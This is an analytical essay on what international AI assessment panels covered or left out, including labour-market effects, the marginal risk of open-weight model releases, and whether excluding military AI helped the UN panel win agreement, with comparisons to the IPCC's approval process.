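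The next edition kept the same limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also sorted its priorities into seven policy areas, none of which is about employment. The nearest, "AI agents in the economy", treats unreliable agents as an obstacle to adoption. Research on jobs would have fitted well there, because agents that companies can trust to work alone are also the kind most likely to replace staff.

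Of these reports, only California's excludes the effects on jobs outright. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to help the state develop an approach to the "deployment, use, and governance" of generative AI. In the executive summary of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that the report "does not cover how AI impacts labor and the future of work". They exclude the environmental effects of data centres in the same sentence. They explain that they concentrated on governing the most capable models, in line with what the working group understood Newsom to want.

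Newsom's request, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, did not require such a narrow reading. "Deployment" and "use" could easily include what employers do with AI. The group also had a chance to reconsider after it published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some people asked for work on the labour economy, and others for better training for workers and students. The group summarised these comments as out-of-scope topics and kept the exclusion. It even cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that found concern about jobs and the economy.

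The exclusion probably did little harm. Readers could see it near the start of the report, and officials in Sacramento could turn to the labour chapter in the International AI Safety Report, published five months earlier.

### The empty seats at Bletchley

The best-known protest about labour was partly about who would attend the Bletchley summit. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. American, European and international union confederations signed it, as did Amnesty International and Mozilla.

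The signatories wrote that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities whom AI affects most. They called it a closed-door event where frontier AI companies would help write the rules. Kate Bell of the TUC said working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table", as Cantwell-Corn (2023) of Connected by Data reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

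The organisers had set the topic aside too. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, lists "mass automation" with misinformation and bias among the wider risks of AI. It leaves them all to existing international and domestic processes so that the summit could focus on misuse and loss of control. Yet the government's discussion paper for the summit had a subsection on labour market disruption. It identified computing, finance and law as the sectors most exposed to current AI, and described the effects on labour markets as uncertain but open to influence.

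The government had a reasonable defence on attendance. It had limited the summit to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused, and had met civil society groups beforehand. Some of these groups attended the summit, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the roundtables. The UK Parliament's records include a statement that participants also discussed how AI might amplify existing inequalities. But the letter had claimed only that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited", not that it was wholly absent.

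A missing topic and a missing group of people need different remedies. A panel can fill a gap in its report by asking an economist for a chapter, without involving any workers. A union leader can also attend a two-day meeting where nobody mentions jobs.

Workers also know things that economists' data may not show. One of the letter's examples was "being fired from your job by algorithm". If the employer then hires a replacement, an economist who counts jobs will find no effect, but a union would hear about the firing from the person who was fired.

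The 2026 safety report had much more input from experts on labour than from workers' representatives. Its senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu, and its informal reviewers included David Autor and Anton Korinek, all prominent in research on automation and work. Bengio and colleagues thank 30 civil society organisations for reviewing the draft. None is a trade union, though one, NASSCOM, represents India's software industry. Perhaps as a result, the chapter deals mostly with employment, wages and inequality, and much less with how employers use AI to manage the staff they keep.

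### What the panels concluded

The 2016 AI100 panel expected gradual change. It predicted that AI would "replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term" and create new kinds of work, though these would be harder to imagine in advance than the jobs it destroyed. The panel thought a wide range of people might feel the effects before long, "from radiologists to truck drivers to gardeners". It called the fear that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation "highly unlikely".

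The panel thought superhuman robots were probably impossible, but it also wrote that a majority of citizens might eventually find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living. It suggested that countries might need a guaranteed basic income.

The panel admitted that it could not easily measure what AI had already done to employment, because a deep recession, competition from China and ordinary software had all changed the labour market in the same years. Economists have since faced a similar problem, with a pandemic in place of the recession.

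By early 2026 there was more evidence on employment to report. Bengio and colleagues called it "mixed" but gave specific findings. National studies in Denmark and the United States had found no discernible link between AI and total employment, but particular groups had done worse. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online platform for freelancers had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelancers who could program machine-learning systems rose by 24%. In the United States, employment in jobs exposed to AI had fallen among younger workers but not among older ones. In Britain, firms whose work was highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

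The chapter also explains why a rise in productivity can either raise or lower employment. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI made people 15–30% more productive at particular tasks. A firm may hire if customers want more of what it sells once it becomes cheaper, but otherwise it can produce the same amount with fewer people.

Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that technology can create jobs that do not yet exist, given enough investment in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. Without that investment, it said, AI may displace workers and shift wealth from labour to the owners of capital. To support the claim about new jobs, the panel noted that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The discussion paper for Bletchley used a similar figure. The figure is weak reassurance for anyone who loses a job now,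 because it doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs over those seven decades got the new ones.

### Two studies of employment

Brynjolfsson came back to the question nine years after the AI100 report, with much better data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which cover millions of workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle do, and followed each age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 until July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, after the researchers allowed for events that affected whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations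 where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

By contrast, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and teaching. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to official records, and compared how earnings and hours had changed for people who did and did not use chatbots. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbots saved users only about 3% of their working time, which helps to explain why so little changed.

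| Study | People covered | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Millions of US workers on company payrolls | Occupations more and less exposed to AI, by age | 13% relative fall for ages 22–25 in the most exposed occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations | Workers who use chatbots and those who do not | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 1% |

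### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a large loss for a small group hardly shows in a national total. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, of whom 2 million are aged 22 to 25 and work in highly exposed occupations. If employment in that group falls by 13%, the country loses 260,000 jobs, or about a quarter of one per cent of all employment. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a loss of that size, although it would matter a great deal to people leaving university.

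The studies also measured different things. The Danish researchers looked at the earnings and hours of people in work, so their figures cannot show jobs that employers decided not to fill. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the British findings in the safety report suggest, chatbot users who already have jobs may see no change in their pay.

On the other hand, the Danish researchers knew who was using AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues knew only which occupations AI could affect, so anything else that hurt young people in those occupations might look like an effect of AI. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson's team found similar results after leaving out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes AI a more plausible cause but does not rule out every other explanation.

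Timing may account for some of the remaining difference. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and not as an agent that could complete long tasks alone. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI then rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. Denmark also has different employers and institutions, but Danish firms can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so strong job protection is not an obvious explanation for the small effects there.

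### Whether "no clear conclusion" was fair

The panels were right not to commit themselves on total employment. The national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect by the time the 2026 safety report appeared. A panel that had predicted mass unemployment in 2016 or 2025 would so far have been wrong.

The safety report did cover young workers. A heading in its labour chapter states that early effects are mixed "but suggest concentrated impacts on certain jobs and on junior workers". That fairly describes what American payroll records show for workers aged 22 to 25. The UN panel did less well, because its executive summary warns about displaced workers in general but does not mention young people or entry-level jobs, where the evidence was strongest. Delegates who relied on the summary could have underestimated how much economists knew.

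The 2016 panel also deserves some credit for its example of partial automation, software that had taken over some of the work of first-year lawyers. But it did not ask how law firms would train senior lawyers if they stopped hiring junior ones, a question that employers in many professions now have to answer.

Waiting for better evidence is also easier to defend for jobs than for loss of control. Employment figures are published monthly, the changes have so far been gradual, and a government can expand training or benefits after a problem appears. Waiting still has a downside, since people who miss their first job in a profession may never enter it. Bengio and colleagues also found that studies of retraining, the most common proposal for helping displaced workers, show mixed results.

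Waiting will help only if someone collects the right data. The 2026 safety report notes that most researchers still rely on exposure because figures on actual use by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States. Denmark has collected such figures by asking workers which AI tools they use and linking the answers to official records. Other governments could do the same, and also ask employers about jobs they have decided not to fill.

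## Whether panels neglected open-weight models

Panels covered open-weight models. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report have a chapter on them, and the UN panel gave them a box of about a page. But no panel has settled how much danger releasing such a model adds. The safety report also stopped covering how free models affect competition, just after Chinese companies had released some of the best ones.

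### Which reports covered them

The early reports came before the debate over open-weight models took its present form. AI100's 2016 panel thought no general-purpose AI existed yet, so there was none to release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI begins its short history of open-source AI with BLOOM, a language model from 2022, three years after the EU guidelines and a year after AI100's second report. OpenAI had released the weights of a much smaller language model, GPT-2, in 2019, so the 2021 panel had at least one example to consider, but no record of what happens when many companies release their models' weights.

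The most detailed assessment came from a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden requested it in his executive order of October 2023, and the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict releases for now, but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Bengio lists open-weight models among the topics added to the safety report after its interim edition of May 2024.

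| Report | Space given to open-weight models | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | The whole report, about 50 pages | Whether future models will justify restrictions |
| Bengio, 2025 | About 8 pages | Whether open releases help or harm competition |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | About 6 pages | Whether protections against misuse work in practice |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | A one-page box, a comparison table and a few short passages | None listed among its evidence gaps |

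The UN panel's box is mostly favourable to open models. It describes developers in poorer countries adapting them to predict crop yields and read medical scans, then warns that nobody can withdraw a capable model after its release. It calls for testing before release but does not explain what testers should compare a model with. That question is central to the NTIA report and the 2025 safety report.

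The definition NTIA had to work with also excluded the models behind some of the clearest harm. The executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA's July 2024 report found no open-weight image generator with more than ten billion. People were already using smaller ones to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA discussed these images anyway, explaining that it was extrapolating from smaller models, and its report would have been much more reassuring if it had read the order more strictly.

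### Marginal risk step by step

The main tool in this debate is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who might use the model to do what.
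2. Work out how large that risk is without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In January 2025 Bengio reported a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure. Kapoor and Bommasani were both in the group that wrote that report, so the endorsement was not entirely independent, but most of those who commented to NTIA had also agreed with the approach.

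An assessment of a model's release depends heavily on what the assessor compares the release with. Suppose a company wants to release a model, and researchers test how often novices can use it to complete one step of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Since users can strip the safeguards from a released model, the researchers test it without them, and 10% of the novices succeed. The figures in this example are invented.

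| Novices' alternative to the new model | Success rate with the alternative | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 3% | 7 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 9% | 1 point |
| A closed model, after the user has got round its safeguards | 11% | Nothing |

A critic can truthfully say that the release makes novices five times as likely to succeed as they would be with a search engine, and the company can truthfully say that it adds one percentage point. To choose between these claims, an assessor has to know what an attacker would use if the company kept the weights private. If a good open-weight model is already available, the company has the better argument. The last row of the table is more doubtful, because it assumes that novices can get round a closed model's safeguards and that its owner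 won't notice. NTIA considered it unclear how much easier it is to misuse an open model than to trick a closed one.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so the release seemed to add very little risk. But the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The release looks much more worrying when compared with a world that had no such models, although a good test score does not prove that a model can make a novice competent in a laboratory.

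The choice of baseline sometimes matters less, and comparison with a baseline can reveal serious dangers as well as give reason to dismiss doubtful ones. According to Bengio, early studies found that people with a 2023 chatbot obtained information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. By contrast, several studies found that the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

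### How small additions mount up

Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises the success rate by no more than two percentage points over the best open-weight model so far. With internet search, 2% of people succeed. Companies then release six open-weight models in turn, each adding 1.5 points. The regulator approves all six, which together raise the success rate to 11%, but would have rejected a single model that raised it that much.

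Bengio called this a "boiling frog" scenario in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning a year later. Companies can also make approval easier for one another, because once one has released a dangerous model, a rival's equally dangerous model adds almost no risk by this measure. NTIA denied that the existence of one unsafe model makes it wise to release another. But when it considered restrictions, it counted only the risks that future models would add to those already available, and a rival could use the same argument to defend its release.

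Bengio proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable and keeping that limit fixed. In the example, a limit of 6% would have stopped the third release. Governments have not agreed on such a limit. Total risk can also fall as defences improve, for instance if companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences.

Comparisons also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses DeepSeek's R1, a step-by-step reasoning model, to argue that a comparison made at release cannot show how much harm will follow. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around such a model's safeguards, and others can weaken those safeguards further by training the model.

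Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that without a baseline, a regulator could condemn any release, since even a chemistry textbook can help a poisoner. An assessor who looked only at what the 2023 chatbots would reveal about biological weapons might have called for a ban without noticing that people could find as much with a search engine. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk method partly to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than those for equally risky alternatives.

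The reply is strongest after a dangerous model is already public. Nobody can recall every copy of a released model, and even the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fits on a USB stick. Blocking the next model of equal ability would then protect hardly anyone, and governments would do more good by spending the money on defences. A fixed limit is most useful before any open-weight model has crossed it. Regulators therefore need both a fixed limit, to decide how far successive releases should go, and an estimate of marginal risk, to judge whether stopping a particular release would help.

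The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. This is practical, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model well below them next year may be as capable as the best are today. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds for biology too, open-weight models should by now have similar abilities, and users can remove their safeguards.

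Developers may be able to make those safeguards harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can make models resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. To test its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that they still fell short of its fixed thresholds for high capability. A comparison with rival models could not have shown whether they reached those thresholds.

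### Competition and dependence

The panels at first considered the economic and strategic side of openness as well as misuse. NTIA discussed both at length. It worried that "countries of concern" would build on American models and so get around US limits on chip exports. It also hoped that other countries would adopt American open models, which would help the United States set international norms for AI.

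In 2025 Bengio called the effect of open weights on competition a "key evidence gap". Open weights let small companies build products on models they could never afford to train, so they probably increase competition among applications. They could increase or reduce competition among the companies that train the models. A large company that releases its weights may see its model become the industry standard, use outsiders' improvements for free and recruit the people who made them. NTIA added that having many products can give a false impression of competition if they all depend on a few companies' computing power and staff.

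Both reports took their main examples from American companies. NTIA wrote that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and Bengio's example of an emerging standard was Llama. These examples soon became outdated. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. By August, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models that month, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists Mistral in Europe and Falcon in the United Arab Emirates among the contributors to open-weight AI.

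NTIA's reasoning has held up better than its assumption about who would lead. If free models spread the influence of the country that makes them, China now gains some of the benefit NTIA hoped the United States would get. NTIA also noted that American restrictions would leave the risks in place if other countries kept releasing models, and R1 made that objection to restrictions much harder to dismiss.

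The 2026 safety report mentions the Chinese developers' progress but does not discuss what it means for competition or for the countries that use their models. The report had dropped the chapter on market concentration and moved open-weight models from the part on risks to the part on managing them. The key evidence gap in the new chapter is whether technical protections against misuse work in practice.

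The UN panel addresses part of the strategic question by counting local control as an advantage of open weights. But it doesn't consider what else a country might import with them, such as a political slant. Elsewhere in its report, the panel cites a study across 37 countries which found that language models give more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. A ministry that runs a foreign model on its own servers may still get that model's slant. The panel also describes concentration among AI companies but doesn't assess whether open weights reduce it. So neither of the 2026 reports answered the question that Bengio called a key gap in 2025.

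### An open question and a narrowing

The test for a decisive omission hardly applies to misuse, because the panels covered the subject. They left the marginal risk of open models unresolved, but the evidence gave them little choice. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to judge that risk. Bengio wrote in 2025 that most studies did not measure it, and in November 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations made no systematic comparison with a baseline. However, the panels could have explained more clearly how much the answer depends on the baseline.

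Coverage of competition narrowed between editions. The subject at least partly meets the condition about later events, because open releases changed which companies and countries supply capable models. R1 may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to release weights again, though OpenAI could have had other reasons. The subject was clearly foreseeable by 2026, since NTIA had discussed it in 2024 and advised the government to track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

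Fuller coverage probably would not have changed what readers did. A government choosing between a rented American model and a free Chinese one would have found an up-to-date assessment useful, but the 2025 chapter and the NTIA report already explained most of the trade-offs, and neither 2026 panel had strong evidence on competition to add.

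## Whether leaving a topic out wins agreement

Defenders of an exclusion often say that the report would not exist without it. For the UN panel, they argue that governments would not otherwise have consented to the panel. Readers can partly check such claims against voting records, lists of nominees and deleted passages, which show who agreed to what and which objections remained.

### Two decisions at the United Nations

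The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference without a vote on 26 August 2025, though the United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So the US delegation was willing to be the only one voting no that morning, but it did not ask for a vote on the AI panel.

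The agreed terms included the military exclusion, which is some evidence that the exclusion helped win agreement. But states made other concessions too. According to CADE, the June draft included plans for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft reduced this to a declaration, and the final text calls only for consultations on "common understandings". The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, did not mention weapons when it listed what it had pressed for: a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Global Dialogue, and continuity.

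The agreement lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

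The Associated Press reported that the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained of the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the forty he recommended were Americans.

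Lovelace's reported objections did not mention military AI. She urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", the first of which was international peace and security. Military AI would fall under that mission, so excluding it had left the panel with the part of AI that the United States least wanted the UN to handle. But the United States had also voted against UN exchanges on military AI two months earlier, so it may not have preferred a panel on weapons.

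Ukraine supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that these raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

Dropping a topic can satisfy a government that objects to it. The United States objected to the UN having a role in AI governance, and Ukraine objected to a person, so changing the topics would not have won either country's agreement.

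Russia's votes fit the defenders' claim better. In December 2025 it voted against the resolution that set up exchanges on military AI, and in February it voted for a panel confined to civilian AI. A government that wanted to keep scientists away from its weapons would vote this way. But Russia also had a national on the panel, which gave it another reason to vote yes.

The December resolution passed with 167 votes, 50 more than the panel's members received. Most states were therefore prepared to discuss military AI at the UN over the objections of two major military powers. But they were voting only for informal talks, and some might have opposed a standing panel of scientists examining their own armed forces. The totals are also hard to compare, because 72 of the 193 member states recorded neither a vote nor an abstention in the February vote on the panel's members.

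The panel continued its work despite opposition from the United States, the country that leads the world in AI. According to Brookings (2026), the panel's first report informed the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, for which the UN convened all 193 member states. Losing the support of several leading AI countries might have made the panel's work harder, and leaving the topic out may have helped to prevent that.

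### What the negotiators argued about

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Oweke wrote that any such panel has to balance government involvement against scientific independence. Governments take a scientific body seriously if it attends to their priorities and circumstances, and if they are too little involved, its findings can become irrelevant to policy. Too much involvement damages the science, because scientists need freedom to report evidence that governments dislike.

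The negotiators disagreed about where to strike that balance. Developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides readily agreed to protect the panel from large technology companies, although Oweke notes that four of its forty members work mainly for American ones.

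Because governments could not agree on detailed rules, they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution does not explain how the panel should review drafts or make decisions. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member states sets such rules. The AI panel had to write its own. Its members meet mostly online, and most do not know UN procedure.

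This omission did help win agreement, and it left the panel to do the work the negotiators had avoided. At the February vote, Britain asked the new members to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

Oweke's account of the disputes does not mention the military exclusion. States had already accepted this limit in the Global Digital Compact in 2024, so there may have been little left to argue about by 2025. If so, most delegations came to the talks already assuming the exclusion, rather than conceding it to save the talks. It could still have been necessary, because a proposal to remove it could have caused a dispute.

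### The country missing from the safety report

In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio listed advisers nominated by 30 countries, including Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists advisers nominated by 29. The only change between the two lists of countries is that the United States left.

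Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition, though he said it had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and it is unclear whether the government disliked the contents or was simply withdrawing from international agreements.

The second explanation is more likely. The 2025 edition was written under President Biden, but in February 2025 his successor's government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported that Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That September, a month after the UN adopted the terms for its panel, the US government rejected international oversight of AI at the General Assembly, according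 to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

The 2026 edition had a narrower scope than its predecessor, but narrowing it did not keep the United States or attract anyone new, and Bengio had not promised that it would.

Leaving a topic out can also lose support. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues warn in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that a report confined to the risks of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing its economic benefits, and name China and France as examples. But a broader report gives governments more to disagree about. The Irish representative had already published a brief dissent to the 2024 interim edition, calling its general tone "excessively negative". Ireland, China and France still all nominated advisers for both full editions.

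### Tolerating a report and approving one

The writers did not have to change the report when the United States withdrew. Bengio and colleagues state that the governments' nominees gave "technical feedback only" and that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government can therefore back the report without accepting all its findings. One that dislikes a passage can complain, publish a dissent or withdraw its name, but the passage stays in the report.

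The IPCC needs much more agreement, because governments take part at the start and end of the process. They first approve an outline of the chapters and the points each should cover. Each of three working groups of scientists then writes a full report, which can run to more than 1,000 pages, and a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments comment on drafts of both. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the final sessions, describes how delegates meet for about five days to approve the summary line by line, with the text projected on a screen. The scientists attend and judge whether each proposed change matches the full report.

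| Report | Who sets the scope | Who approves the text | What an objecting government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, through the outline | Governments, line by line for the summary | Hold up a sentence in the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers | Chair and writers | Comment, dissent or withdraw its support |
| UN AI panel | General Assembly, then the panel | The panel | Vote against the members or against continuing the mandate |

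Approval is hard to get even when each government rarely objects. If 107 governments attend and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting to any given sentence, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁰⁷, or about 34%. Roughly two sentences in three would meet at least one objection. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real governments coordinate and scientists can often find wording that satisfies an objector. A panel whose writers have full discretion could receive just as many objections and still publish every sentence.

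### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on reducing emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft included diagrams that sorted countries into four income groups and tracked each group's emissions over time. They showed that most of the recent growth came from developing economies, especially China.

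UN climate negotiations divide countries into only two groups, developed and developing, and expect more of the first. Some governments objected to diagrams in a UN climate report that used a finer classification, and the diagrams were removed. Governments were negotiating a new climate agreement at the time, and the finer classification might have exposed some of them to new demands. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the scientists chairing the session, told the Associated Press (2014) that governments felt such presentations "can cause harm for them". *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) cites David Victor, who helped write the report, as identifying Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors.

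The dispute had begun years earlier, over the report's outline. According to *The Politics of Approval*, many developed countries wanted the report to assess how to categorise countries, and the larger emitters resisted chapter headings that would have raised the question. The full report still covered the subject, so the countries fought over it again in the summary.

The same session also cut the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, who helped lead that part of the report, wrote that governments would approve it only after almost 75% of the text was deleted. In their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), the co-chairs acknowledged that they had removed text because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. They added that the authors had agreed to the final wording and that the full report was unaffected.

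In this case the deletions clearly helped to win approval. The objectors had the power to block the text, and every government present approved the summary after the scientists removed the disputed material. The authors disagreed about whether the deletions were worth it. Victor said governments will always use such power to avoid anything inconvenient, while Navroz Dubash and other authors thought government approval gave the summary more weight than an ordinary technical report.

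Readers also lost less than the deletions suggest, because the full report still contained the analysis and *Science* published one of the missing charts that July. The UN panel's exclusion, by contrast, applies before anyone writes, so there is no fuller version with a chapter on military AI that a journal could publish.

### What exclusion bought

The Berlin session is the best evidence that leaving something out can win signatures. The EU's expert group offers weaker evidence that it can keep members, since two who had reportedly threatened to leave stayed after the group cut its section on long-term risks. For the UN panel, the exclusion probably made adoption without a vote easier and may have helped keep Russia's support. It did not win American support for the panel, nor did the safety report's narrower scope win American support for that report.

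No one can know whether states would have created the UN panel without the exclusion, or what the panel would have reported. The exclusion may have been necessary to create the panel, but anyone who claims this would need to name a government that would have blocked it otherwise and explain how, since the General Assembly can act by majority vote. The negotiating drafts identify no such government.

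They would also need to show that nothing milder would have worked. When consensus failed, the IPCC's early rules allowed differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded. The interim safety report recorded Ireland's dissent in much the same way, without removing anything. A footnote might satisfy a government that only disagrees with a finding about its weapons, but probably not one that fears any published finding about them.

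If a delegation proposes lifting the military limit, even for a single brief, when the panel's mandate comes up for review, other governments will have to accept the change or object to it. Their responses would be better evidence of whether the exclusion helps win agreement than anything in the record so far.
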